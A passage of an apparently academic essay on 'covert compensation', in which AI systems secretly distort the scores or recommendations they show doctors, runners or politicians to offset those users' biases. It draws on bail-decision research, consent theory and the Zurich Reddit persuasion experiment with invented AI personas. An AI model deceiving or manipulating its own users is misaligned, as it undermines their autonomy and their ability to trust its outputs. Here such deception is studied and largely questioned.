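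Guessing wrong could cause a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy is safe under every possible reward function. If a system's worst possible mistake would leave the person 10 units worse off, then every policy it could adopt would leave them at least 5 units worse off under some reward function.

The solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, and often agree. For example, the developer could ask the doctor to rate the severity of each case before deciding. For a patient whose severity is 7, the doctor who misreads would give a 5, while the one who requires a higher score would give a 7. This works only if he answers sincerely. The developer could also tell him how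 his earlier patients fared. A doctor who had misjudged them might then change his decisions, if he believed the report and cared about it.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats it. She stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will beat her. Both motives lead to the same action, but one could tell them apart by learning whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. Asking the doctor for his estimate can provide the same kind of evidence.

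How to describe the correction also depends on which values the developer attributes to the doctor. A false score of 9 helps him if he wants to treat everyone who scores 6 or higher, but defeats his purpose if he wants to treat patients in one group only when they score at least 8. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the second case overriding his preferences, meaning that the system puts him in a situation where he acts badly by his own values.

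The first criterion can be met despite this result. It measures harm against G, so even a developer who doesn't know what the doctor wants can show that patients lose something. Private information is a bigger obstacle. It doesn't arise in the main model because the observer knows the environment and the person's behaviour completely.

### Detecting mistakes in bail decisions

Economists have studied the problem of private information in courts. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go free until trial. New York City asks its judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, so the goal is fixed in advance, as G is in the doctor's case.

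Researchers can see how a judge's prediction turned out only for defendants who went free. As *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes, a detained defendant always appears in court, so nobody learns whether he would have come on his own. Economists call this the selective-labels problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), past bail decisions therefore hide the outcomes that risk-assessment tools try to predict. Statistical methods for missing data can partly correct for this.

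Whether researchers can observe a defendant's behaviour also depends partly on whether he could pay bail. In the data used in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges set bail for 31 per cent of defendants, and 45 per cent of those eventually went free.

Rambachan proves that without further assumptions, no record of a judge's decisions could reveal a mistake. One could always explain the decisions by supposing that the judge cares about every characteristic of the defendant, or that he somehow knew that everyone he detained would have fled. Rambachan rules out the first explanation by limiting which characteristics may affect what the judge wants. For instance, he allows that a judge may be harsher on one race, but assumes that the judge treats a defendant's past missed court dates only as evidence of risk. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have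 in mind. To rule out the second explanation, Rambachan relies on New York assigning judges to cases more or less at random.

Suppose two judges see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and 11 of those miss court. The 10 he detained might all have missed court or all have appeared, so between 11 and 21 of the 100 would have missed court if he had released everyone. The strict judge releases 60 out of 100, and 6 of those miss court. Since his defendants are similar, between 5 and 15 of the 40 he detained would have missed court if released, which is at most 37.5 per cent.

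Now suppose that the strict judge also releases some defendants with worse records, and 45 per cent of them miss court. He has released people who were riskier on average than the ones he jailed. Whatever he learned about them in the courtroom, he would have done better to detain more of the riskier defendants and release more of the safer ones. Rambachan's test looks for this kind of misranking. A judge passes only if

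max μ₁(x) ≤ min μ̄₀(x),

where μ₁(x) is the share of released defendants of type x who missed court, and μ̄₀(x) is the largest share of detained defendants of type x who could have missed it. The comparison covers only defendants who are alike in the characteristics that may affect what the judge wants.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Each had heard at least 5,000 cases in his sample, and together they had heard 243,118. He ran the test under four assumptions about what judges may care about: none of the defendant's characteristics, only race, race and age, or race and the seriousness of the charge. Depending on the assumption, 12 to 14 of the judges failed at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. After he corrected for the number of tests, 5 to 8 still failed.

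The lowest of these figures, 5 out of 25, is the basis for the paper's headline estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The published version (Rambachan 2024) kept this estimate. It applies only to the 25 busiest of the 265 judges in the full sample. It is also a lower bound, because the test can miss a judge whose mistakes are small.

The judges who failed mostly treated very risky and very safe defendants as more alike than they were. Their largest misrankings all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most involved black defendants. The finding about black defendants is somewhat less certain, because a check on random assignment failed only for young black defendants. But Rambachan got similar results with a method that did not rely on random assignment.

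Swaminathan cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that biased judges affect outcomes and that algorithms can do better. It compared New York judges' combined decisions with an algorithm's. Rambachan points out that its conclusions depend on assuming that judges all have the same preferences, apply them equally to every defendant, and don't differ in their private information. The study therefore can't establish that any particular judge is biased.

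The doctor would be harder to test in this way. Rambachan's main analysis assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, which is reasonable for a medical test, because testing for a heart attack doesn't affect whether the patient has had one. But treatment is supposed to change the outcome. If a treated patient recovers, the developer still doesn't know whether the patient needed the treatment.

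### When the correcting system is wrong

Swaminathan and Danks write that AI systems, unlike humans, "are not subject to cognitive biases or emotional influences", but concede that this depends on the training data and that many AI systems are as biased as humans, or more so. The concession matters because the developer usually measures the doctor's bias against the system's own score.

Suppose that the system overestimates severity by 2 points for one group, and the doctor has learned to allow for this. A patient whose true severity is 5 gets a score of 7. The doctor reads it as a 5 and rightly sends her home. By the system's score, he appears to be undertreating a patient at 7, so the system displays a 9 for the next such patient. He reads that as a 7 and treats her unnecessarily, because the correction has cancelled out his adjustment, which was the only safeguard against the system's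 error.

The same could happen to a child welfare worker who gives less weight to a risk score because she knows it overestimates the risk for poor families. To distinguish her from a biased worker, the developer needs a measure of the families' outcomes that depends on neither her decisions nor the score.

AI systems can pick up such errors from the human decisions they learn from. Gulati and colleagues warn that past legal and admissions decisions used as training data reflect the gambler's fallacy, the habit of letting earlier cases influence a judgement about an unrelated one. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* adds that bail models can overestimate risk because their data are out of date, and that these models can contain implicit moral bias while appearing scientifically objective.

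Even when a person has been shown to be biased, a system may make better decisions in only some of that person's cases. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed his test. Since nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, he compared the worst results consistent with the data. When the algorithm decided only the cases with very high or very low predicted risk, where the judges had made their mistakes, it did at least as well as the judges and up to 20 per cent better. When it decided every case, it did up to 25 per cent worse under some ways of weighing needless detention against missed court dates. Rambachan suggests that in the remaining cases these judges may have had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

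This supports correcting a biased person selectively, so the developer should identify the cases where the doctor does worse than the system and leave his other decisions alone.

### How sure the developer must be

Suppose that the doctor is about to send home a patient with a score of 7, and that a false 9 would change his mind. If he is biased, the correction gains 4 units of benefit for the patient. If he knows something that the system doesn't, it costs 6 units, perhaps because the treatment has serious side effects. If p is the probability that he is biased, the expected gain is

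4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6.

The correction is worthwhile only if p is above 60 per cent. In general, p must exceed the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If treatment gained the patient 12 units instead of 4, p would only have to exceed one third. If deceiving the doctor counts as a further harm of 1 unit, whether or not the correction helps, the threshold in the original case rises to 70 per cent.

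Here p is specific to the decision at hand, and a study of a whole profession rarely provides it. Suppose the developer knows that 30 per cent of a hospital's doctors misread patients from a certain group, but not which doctors. Of 100 patients from that group with a score of 7, 30 see one of these doctors. One patient in ten has a good reason not to have the treatment, which every doctor notices but the system doesn't. The doctors who misread the group send home all 30 of their patients, 3 of them rightly. The other doctors rightly send home 7 of their 70.

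In total, 37 patients are sent home, 27 of them wrongly, so the probability of bias is 73 per cent. If the system shows every doctor a 9, and this always persuades them to treat, it gains 27 × 4 = 108 units and loses 10 × 6 = 60, a net gain of 48, even though most of the doctors were unbiased.

But if one patient in five has a hidden reason, the correction does more harm than good. It sends 24 patients home wrongly and 20 rightly, gaining 96 units and losing 120. The break-even point is one patient in six. The developer can't easily find out whether the actual rate is above or below that, because the system doesn't record these reasons.

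If he knew which doctors misread the group and adjusted only their screens, the correction would be worthwhile as long as fewer than two patients in five had a hidden reason. With evidence about individual doctors, then, whether the correction is worthwhile depends much less on information the system lacks. The first criterion also appears to require such evidence, since it refers to the specific values of the person using the system.

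Such evidence is hard to get. Even the busiest judge in New York had fewer than two cases for each combination of recorded characteristics, so Rambachan had to group defendants by predicted risk before he could test any judge. A doctor may see only a few dozen patients a year from one group with a score of 6 or 7. A hospital that tested 200 unbiased doctors at the 5 per cent level would also expect to flag about 10 by chance. The evidence also goes out of date because, as Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge, people's values can vary substantially over time and between situations.

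Without evidence about a particular doctor, the system could rely on evidence about doctors in general. In the hospital example, this can produce a net benefit, and someone who cares only about total benefit might accept it. But the system would deceive 70 unbiased doctors out of every 100 because the other 30 are biased. It is also somewhat odd to judge a doctor by his group's record in order to stop him from judging patients by theirs, although he has much less at stake than a patient who goes untreated.

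Group-level evidence better supports open measures that apply to everyone. The hospital could show the whole department how often its doctors send such patients home, or ask every doctor to record a reason for going against the score. These reasons would also give the developer some of the information the system lacks.

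## Reasonable belief that those affected would consent

If a hospital corrects scores without knowing which of its doctors are biased, some patients will get treatment they would be better off without. Patients might accept that risk in return for protection against biased doctors. The second criterion requires the developer to have good grounds for believing that a reasonable patient would accept it.

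### Whose consent counts

Someone who consents gives up a complaint he would otherwise have. If the patient agrees to the correction, he can't complain later that the hospital put a false score in his record or exposed him to side effects. But he can't give up the doctor's complaint about being deceived, just as a tenant can't consent to a police search of the flat next door. Deceiving a doctor who hasn't agreed therefore needs a separate justification.

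Nearly everyone who needs treatment would consent to it, but the patient also has to consent to software misleading the doctor into offering it. A patient who learned that his doctor undertreats people like him might ask for another doctor. He may prefer the correction to going untreated and still prefer a fair doctor to both. A developer who compares the correction only with doing nothing will overestimate how many patients would choose it. The secrecy also affects the patient, because it hides the bias that might have led him to ask for someone else.

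Swaminathan and Danks define the affected people as those whom the user's values harm, which leaves out anyone whom the correction harms. For example, two patients each have a true score of 7, and a ward manager gives the only free bed to whoever has the higher score on the screen. If the system shows one patient's score as 9 to offset the doctor's bias, the other patient goes home. He has good reason to refuse consent, but his refusal doesn't count under the criterion because the doctor's bias never harmed him.

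Sometimes the affected person is the user. A runner recovering from a knee injury has an app that recommends a distance each day, and she always runs 2 kilometres further than it recommends. When 5 kilometres is safe, the app recommends 3, and she runs 5. She is both the person deceived and the person protected, so her consent would do far more to justify the deception than the patient's does. Her consent is also harder to get, because if the app told her about the adjustment, she would see a 3, work out that the safe distance was 5, and run 7. Swaminathan and Danks warn that explicitly asking for consent "could serve to undo the benefits of compensation".

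The need for secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not asking the patient, because the correction depends on the doctor's ignorance, not the patient's. A hospital could ask patients on admission whether its software may adjust what it reports to their doctors. The doctors would soon learn that the system adjusts some scores, but they still wouldn't know which ones or by how much.

Asking patients would also bring in information missing from the record, since some of them knew that a clinic was already treating them. A patient who answers "no, the clinic is already treating me" has refused the correction and explained why it would have been a mistake.

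### The argument from hypothetical consent

Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give if asked, though nobody has asked. The argument that it makes the correction fair to the patient runs roughly as follows:

1. The patient would agree to the correction if someone explained it to him beforehand.
2. Nobody can ask him, or asking would defeat the purpose.
3. When nobody can ask a person, doing what he would have agreed to respects him as much as doing what he did agree to.
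4. So the correction does not wrong the patient.

The first premise is only as well supported as the developer's evidence about the doctors. In the earlier hospital example, showing every doctor a 9 did more good than harm only if fewer than one patient in six had a hidden reason not to have the treatment. An informed patient might well agree if the rate were lower than that but should refuse if it were higher, so a developer who doesn't know the rate doesn't know whether the patient would consent.

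The second premise is true of the runner, at least if asking means telling her exactly what the app does, but it is mostly false of patients.

The third premise gets its appeal from emergencies. People commonly justify operating on an unconscious accident victim by saying that she would have agreed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this kind of justification in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them in an imagined contract, and Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

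In one of his examples, the owner of a painting doesn't know on Monday what it is worth and would sell it for 100 dollars, but nobody makes an offer. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday, though an actual sale on Monday would have bound him.

On Dworkin's view, the reasons a person would have had for agreeing may be good reasons to act, but the imagined agreement adds nothing to them. This is a serious problem for the second criterion. If the patient would agree because the treatment would make him better, that benefit is what supports the correction, and the first and third criteria already cover it.

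David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a role for hypothetical consent by distinguishing two senses of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's affairs, while what he calls non-alienation is living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent does nothing for sovereignty, since someone who was never asked had no say, but it can matter for non-alienation.

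Suppose, for instance, that the accident victim is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a blood transfusion for reasons central to her life. The transfusion would do her body as much good as anyone else's, but most people think her likely refusal still matters. Dworkin's objection has trouble explaining why if medical benefit is the only relevant reason. On Enoch's account, her hypothetical refusal matters because the transfusion would make her survival depend on something she rejects.

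Enoch's defence gives the developer only limited help. It justifies acting on hypothetical consent when the person could not be asked, as with the accident victim, but a hospital that could have asked its patients and chose not to has still denied them the final say. The defence also depends on what the particular patient cares about, whereas the criterion as currently worded refers to a reasonable patient.

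### What "reasonable" means

A developer could use the reasonable patient to guess what the real patient would want. Most people want treatment when they are ill, so the developer assumes that an unknown patient does too, and drops the assumption on learning otherwise. Alternatively, the developer could treat the reasonable patient as a standard that the real patient has to meet. A patient who would refuse the correction would then count as unreasonable, and the developer would disregard the refusal.

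If 85 patients in 100 would agree to the correction, both readings allow it for someone about whom the developer knows nothing. Under the first reading, the system stops the correction for any of the other 15 who object. Under the second, it continues even when the developer knows that they object, provided he thinks their reasons are poor. Only the first reading fits Enoch's defence, because the consent of an imagined reasonable person is not evidence of the commitments of someone with different values.

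English and Scottish law uses the idea of a reasonable patient for a narrower purpose. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. This standard helps determine what the doctor must disclose, but the actual patient still decides whether to have the treatment.

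Swaminathan comes closer to the real patient in her thesis. She writes that consent varies with the context, the demographics and the individual, so a system should represent it as a range rather than a single figure. But a developer who estimates that between 60 and 90 per cent of patients like this one would agree still needs a cut-off, and she doesn't give one. The cut-off should presumably be higher when the correction could do more harm to those who would refuse, and when asking patients would be easy.

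Using demographics to predict consent is also risky. If the system infers from a patient's race that he probably wouldn't want an aggressive treatment, it may reproduce the doctor's prejudice and treat it as the patient's consent.

### The thesis's two tests

Swaminathan offers two conditions to help a system determine whether someone would consent. The action must align with the person's stated preferences, and the risk must be minimal and within the range of what the person has consented to before.

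Checking stated preferences lets the developer rely on what the person has actually said. But people usually state preferences about ends, not the means of achieving them. A patient may have told the hospital that he wants every treatment that could help and that he wants his records to be accurate. The correction serves the first wish but violates the second. The runner may have told her app that she wants to protect her knee, but that doesn't mean she agreed to a covert correction, just as someone who wants to lose weight hasn't agreed to a bathroom scale that reads 2 kilograms too high.

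Past consent to risk is a worse guide, because people accept risks in return for something. A woman who accepted a 2 per cent risk of complications to have a burst appendix removed hasn't shown that she would accept the same risk to cure a rash. Small risks also add up. If each correction carries a 0.5 per cent risk of harm and the system corrects a chronically ill patient's score at 20 visits, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 per cent. Each correction might pass the test on its own, even though the patient has never accepted a risk as high as 10 per cent.

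The test also works badly for the people the correction is meant to help. If doctors have undertreated a group for years, its members have had fewer chances to accept the risks of serious treatment, so their records will contain little evidence of consent. A system that relies on those records could conclude that they wouldn't want treatments their doctors never offered them.

Swaminathan and Danks also suggest borrowing methods from social casework, where people often have to give consent while their own values conflict. These methods suit the runner, who wants a long run today and a healthy knee next year. But a caseworker can talk to the client, so the methods are more useful for obtaining someone's actual consent than for guessing whether they would consent.

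### Asking without spoiling the effect

Psychologists face the runner's problem whenever an experiment works only if the participants don't know what it is about. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, current research codes permit deception only when there is no feasible alternative, and they require researchers to tell participants about it afterwards and let them withdraw their data. These rules are harder to follow in online studies, because a participant who closes the browser halfway through never gets the explanation.

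Covert correction resembles a study from which participants can no longer withdraw, because the doctor never learns what the system did and has no chance to opt out. Swaminathan and Danks agree with the research codes that deception should be a last resort, but the criteria include no equivalent of the codes' duty to explain the deception afterwards.

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman, 2005) proposed asking beforehand as well. Under authorised deception, researchers use the consent form to tell people that some aspects of the study have been deliberately misdescribed, that an independent ethics panel has checked the description of the risks, and that someone will explain the deception at the end. Participants know that something in the description is false, but not what, and can decline to take part.

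Warning participants that they may be deceived does not necessarily ruin an experiment. In a study of a placebo treatment for experimentally induced pain, Andrea Martin and Joel Katz (2010) found that adding authorised deception to the consent process did not affect the size of the placebo effect. That is encouraging, although a single laboratory session gives people little time to work out what the deception is.

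The runner's app could do the same. When she installs it, it could display a notice that it sometimes adjusts its recommendations to offset people's habits and won't reveal when or by how much. If she agrees, she has given general advance consent, meaning she has actually consented to a type of treatment without knowing about each instance. This kind of consent falls between specific consent, which would spoil the effect, and hypothetical consent, which requires no contact with her.

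Some of the effect may still be lost. If she guesses that the app takes off 1 kilometre on average, she may start running 3 kilometres further than it recommends instead of 2. When it shows 3, she would then run 6, which is 1 kilometre too far but better than the 7 she would run with an honest recommendation of 5.

A hospital could ask its doctors for consent in the same way, which would give them a say that the second criterion doesn't. Doctors who misread some patients and want to treat them properly might well agree. A doctor who deliberately holds one group to a higher standard would probably refuse, so the method is least likely to correct the most troubling decisions. Consent is also less free at work than in an experiment, because a volunteer can leave, while a doctor may have to use whatever system the hospital has bought.

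### What people say they accept

Surveys and experiments can give a developer some evidence about what people would agree to. The studies so far mostly concern people who are deceived for their own benefit, so the findings are more relevant to the runner than to the patient.

Emma Levine (2022), in *Community Standards of Deception*, found that people consider deception ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. She identified eight "community standards", rules about deception that most people follow and recognise once someone states them. Chicago Booth, her business school, gives the example of a woman who is already out at a bar when she asks how she looks. She can't change her clothes, so honest criticism would only spoil her night. Levine says that liars often think a lie is acceptable when the person they deceive does not, but that the two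 largely agree when the truth would clearly do unnecessary harm.

It may hurt the doctor to hear that he undertreats some patients, but he could use the information to change. Levine's findings therefore give little reason to think that doctors would prefer not to know. They apply to the runner only if she can't act on the truth, for example because she has tried to stop overrunning and failed.

Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg ran seven studies, with 2,260 participants in total, on the resentment that well-meant lies can cause. They distinguish lies that plainly benefit the person deceived from "paternalistic" lies, where the liar has to make assumptions about what that person would want. Lupoli (2018) reprints this work in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*.

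Most of the studies used a game in which a Sender told the participant how a coin had landed, and the participant called heads or tails. A correct call earned one prize and an incorrect call another. Only the Sender knew what the prizes were, and the Sender gained nothing either way. The Sender could steer the participant towards the second prize by lying about the coin. The participant then learned the truth and judged the Sender.

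In the first study, which 192 people completed, some participants would get one lottery ticket for a correct call and two tickets for the same lottery for an incorrect one. A lie that got them the second ticket was plainly in their interest. Other participants would get either a 50 per cent chance of 1 dollar or a 25 per cent chance of 2.25 dollars, prizes that a separate group had liked about equally. The Sender could only guess which of these a participant would prefer.

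Across the studies, people appreciated lies that plainly benefited them and thought worse of those who told paternalistic ones. They doubted that these liars meant well, felt that the lies violated their autonomy, and thought the liars had misjudged what they wanted. They disliked paternalistic lies even when the lies got them the prize they preferred. Liars who explained their good intentions reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

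The liars, however, tended to believe they were helping. Of the 148 Senders in a pilot study, 44 lied. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.32 to the statement that they had chosen the message in the other person's best interest. They had little basis for this confidence, since people liked the two prizes about equally. A developer who sincerely believes that users would thank him may have just as little basis for it, which is a good reason for the criterion to require a justified belief and not just a sincere one. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* reports the researchers' advice to avoid even well-intended lies unless one can be sure of the other person's preferences.

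(The experiments themselves relied on deception. There was no Sender, and a computer produced the messages.)

These results suggest that how confident a developer can be of a patient's consent depends on the type of treatment. A cheap and safe treatment for a serious illness is like the second lottery ticket, and the developer can be fairly confident that patients want it. An operation that might cure the patient or leave him worse off is more like the choice between lotteries. Two equally reasonable patients could choose differently, so the developer can't learn what either would want by imagining a reasonable patient.

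Swaminathan cites an experiment in *When AI doctors lie about diagnosis* (Mao, Hu and Kim, 2024) as evidence that patients accept helpful lies. Laypeople judged a human or AI doctor who told the full truth about a diagnosis, a partial lie meant to protect the patient, or a full lie. They accepted the full truth and the partial lie about equally. Swaminathan correctly emphasises that they accepted full lies more readily from an AI doctor than from a human one, but she doesn't mention that full lies were the least acceptable option overall.

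The benefit to the patient also differs. A lie to him about his own diagnosis spares him distress, whereas the overstated score given to his doctor gets him treatment. Patients might therefore be more willing to accept the false score, but the experiment did not test this.

A survey in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) is closer to the doctor's case, because the lies in it are meant to help a third party. It asked 147 people to imagine searching a building for earthquake victims with a teammate. In one scenario, a searcher falsely reports that an area is clear so that the teammate will go elsewhere and the pair will work more efficiently. In another, the searcher gives a short false explanation for taking a strange route because the true one would take too long to give. Of the participants, 49 judged a human misleading a human, 50 judged a robot misleading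 a human, and 48 judged a human misleading a robot.

Most participants clearly supported or clearly opposed misleading a teammate for the greater good. It made little difference whether a human or a robot misled the human teammate, but participants were more comfortable when the robot was the one misled. Support for the false explanation fell when they learned that a human teammate would find out.

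When opinion is this divided, a developer can't infer a reasonable person's view from the average answer. Half the population might accept the correction and half reject it, without either half being unreasonable. Also, nobody in the survey answered as an earthquake victim, although the victims are the ones who correspond to the patient.

The subject of a system's lie may matter too. PsyPost describes a study in which almost 500 people judged deceptive robots. They accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. They usually blamed developers or other third parties for deceptions they found unacceptable. The overstated score is partly a lie about the world, because it misreports the patient's condition, but it also misleads the doctor about how the system works, so it is hard to say which reaction it would provoke.

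*Unconditional Honesty* (2023) argues that people will approve of a particular lie that prevents harm and still endorse honesty as a rule to follow at all times. Patients may therefore say yes if a developer asks whether software should misreport a score to one biased doctor to protect one sick man. But he is building hospital software that misreports scores to doctors as a policy, and the same patients may say no if he asks whether that should be allowed.

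### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model first guessed the member's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts and tailored the argument to them.

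The members didn't know they were in an experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content. The researchers nevertheless told the model that the users had given informed consent. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it.

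Many members were angry, and the moderators filed a complaint with the university. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

The researchers deceived people for a purpose they thought those people ought to accept, although the experiment is not a case of covert compensation because they weren't correcting anyone's bias. They could plausibly have argued for hypothetical consent. Members of this forum ask strangers to change their minds, so a reasonable member might not care whether a good argument came from a person or a machine.

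Public anger doesn't show whether most of the forum's millions of members would have consented, and people may object more strongly to a deception they discover than to one they hear about in advance. The researchers still had no justified belief in consent, because the best evidence available was the forum's rule, a stated preference that suggested members would refuse. Swaminathan's first test would therefore have ruled out the experiment.

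Authorised deception might have been possible. A notice could have told members that some comments over the next few months would come from AI as part of a study, without saying which, and let them opt out. This would have required permission from the moderators, who said afterwards that the researchers had not contacted them before the study and that they would have refused.

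## The moral weight of the external goal

The Zurich researchers defended breaking the forum's rules by pointing to the importance of their subject. The third criterion also depends on how important a goal is. The external goal, G, must have "significantly more moral weight than *H*", the user's personal goal, and the developer must have a realistic prospect of achieving G. Swaminathan and Danks don't explain how to compare the two goals or how large a difference is significant.

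### Comparing goals or comparing effects

The simplest method is to compare the goals as wholes. The best treatment for each patient matters much more than a surgeon's wish for interesting operations, so a system that corrects the surgeon meets this criterion. The developer has to make this comparison only once, when designing the system.

He could instead compare what a particular adjustment would gain with what it would lose. Let ΔG be the moral value of the improvement in G, ΔH the value of the user's loss in H, and D the loss in honesty. On this marginal reading, the adjustment passes only if ΔG is significantly greater than ΔH + D.

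The two methods can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a patient could have either of two equally safe operations. The routine one would get her home a day earlier, which is worth 1 unit. The unusual one would teach the surgeon something, which is worth 2 units. Deceiving him does 2 units of harm. If the system slants its report so that he chooses the routine operation, 1 unit is gained and 4 are lost. This is wrong on the marginal reading but permissible if we compare whole goals, because good treatment still matters more than a surgeon's curiosity.

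Suppose a surgeon operates partly to train junior colleagues, who will go on to treat thousands of people. His goal may weigh as much as the best treatment for his own patients, so comparing whole goals rules out correcting him. But he is about to perform a risky operation on a patient who would do better without it, and the trainees watching have already seen it many times. Stopping him would gain 20 units for the patient and lose 1 unit of training and 2 of honesty, so the marginal reading allows the correction.

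The wording of the criterion fits whole goals better. However, the system could deceive the surgeon to save his patient a day in hospital and still meet the other four criteria. The patient loses something if the surgeon gets his way, she would probably consent to the correction, and the system could use the smallest adjustment that works and limit the side effects. In her thesis, Swaminathan defends compensation where there is "a significant risk of harm to others", so she presumably wants the size of the benefit to matter, as it always does on the marginal reading.

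A comparison of whole goals also depends heavily on how the developer describes them. A surgeon who "wants interesting operations" could equally be described as wanting "to keep up rare skills that later patients will need". His decisions are the same, but the second description gives H far more weight. The marginal reading is less affected by this problem because it compares the likely results for the people involved, although the developer still has to value those results.

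Honesty needs to be weighed separately because H doesn't include it. When a doctor misreads patients without knowing it, H has little or no weight, so if the developer weighs G only against H, even a tiny gain for a patient will be enough to justify covert correction. But the doctor has an interest in not being deceived. Swaminathan accepts that the duty to be honest gives way only to "more substantial moral considerations", which implies weighing the gain against honesty as well. Giving honesty a number assumes that enough benefit can outweigh it, and not everyone would agree.

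The marginal reading also changes the role of achievability. Suppose the correction works with probability q. The doctor is deceived either way, but the gain to the patient and the loss to H occur only if it works. The expected gain exceeds the expected cost when

qΔG > qΔH + D, or q > D/(ΔG − ΔH).

For the risky operation, q must be above 2/19, or about 11 per cent. If the patient stood to gain only 5 units, q would have to be above 50 per cent. A large benefit can therefore justify a correction that will probably fail, and requiring a *significantly* greater gain would raise both thresholds. When the developer compares whole goals, he must separately require that the goal be achievable, since otherwise a noble goal could justify a deception with no chance of success. Achieving the goal has to mean making progress towards it, because no hospital will ever diagnose every patient correctly.

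### From racial prejudice to a prejudiced electorate

Racial undertreatment is the easiest case. Whether the doctor is making a mistake or acting on a prejudice, honesty is almost the only thing of moral value on his side. Swaminathan and Danks likewise hold that a personalised system should not advance a user's belief in racial superiority. For a seriously ill patient, ΔG is large and ΔH is close to zero, so both methods allow the correction if the developer can prove the bias.

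The surgeon who favours interesting operations is a harder case because his interest has some value, including to future patients. Only the marginal reading distinguishes between two versions of this case. If he wants to operate on someone who doesn't need surgery, the correction probably passes, because the patient would risk complications for the sake of the surgeon's education. If he is choosing between two operations that are almost equally good for the patient, the correction probably fails.

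Swaminathan's most difficult example is a politician who relies on an AI-based analytics platform. His biases influence his decisions on legislation, but the community he represents shares them. Swaminathan asks whether the system should counteract the biases for the general good when the community doesn't want it to. She answers that it should respect the preferences of the people affected, even if those preferences are objectively "incorrect".

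This answer doesn't follow from the weight criterion. If G is legislation for the general good and H is legislation that serves a prejudice, G has much more weight. The consent criterion might not stop the correction either. The voters would refuse it, but the test is whether a *reasonable* affected person would accept it, and a developer could easily conclude that a reasonable voter wouldn't share the prejudice. Swaminathan's answer requires treating the voters' actual preferences as a veto that moral weight can't override, and the five criteria don't include one.

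It is also unclear whose preferences should prevail. Suppose 80 per cent of a town's voters want a housing rule that would drive out the other 20 per cent, who belong to a minority. Under the criteria, the affected people are those whom the user's values harm. Here that is the minority, who would welcome the correction. We would not let a prejudiced doctor undertreat some of his patients because most of the others agreed with him.

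Swaminathan is probably right that the system should leave the politician alone, but for a different reason. Voters can remove a politician whose decisions they dislike, but they can't hold anyone to account for decisions steered by hidden software, whose developer they never elected. The whole town, including the minority, loses this control, and that loss is separate from both H and the politician's own interest in honesty. A developer who weighs only those two against G will overlook it. The minority's claim to protection remains strong, but a court can protect them openly by striking down the rule.

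### Who sets the goal

The politician's case is troubling partly because a software company would be deciding what counts as good legislation. Swaminathan and Danks mention restrictions "often mandated at national levels", which AI providers and professional associations can add to. But the weight criterion doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree to G, and whether the company could defend its choice in public is a separate question.

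LinkedIn had to make such a choice for Recruiter, a tool that employers use to search for candidates. A machine-learning model ranked candidates by how likely they were to lead to a successful hire. LinkedIn then reordered the results so that men and women appeared near the top in the same proportions as among everyone who met the search criteria (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019, *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*).

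The method fills the list from the top and calculates a minimum for each gender at every position. If 42 per cent of the qualifying candidates are women, the first three places must include at least one woman, because 0.42 × 3 is 1.26, which rounds down to 1. The first five must include at least two. When a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the method takes that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender hasn't reached its maximum.

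In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week test on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the reordered results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 per cent. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all Recruiter users.

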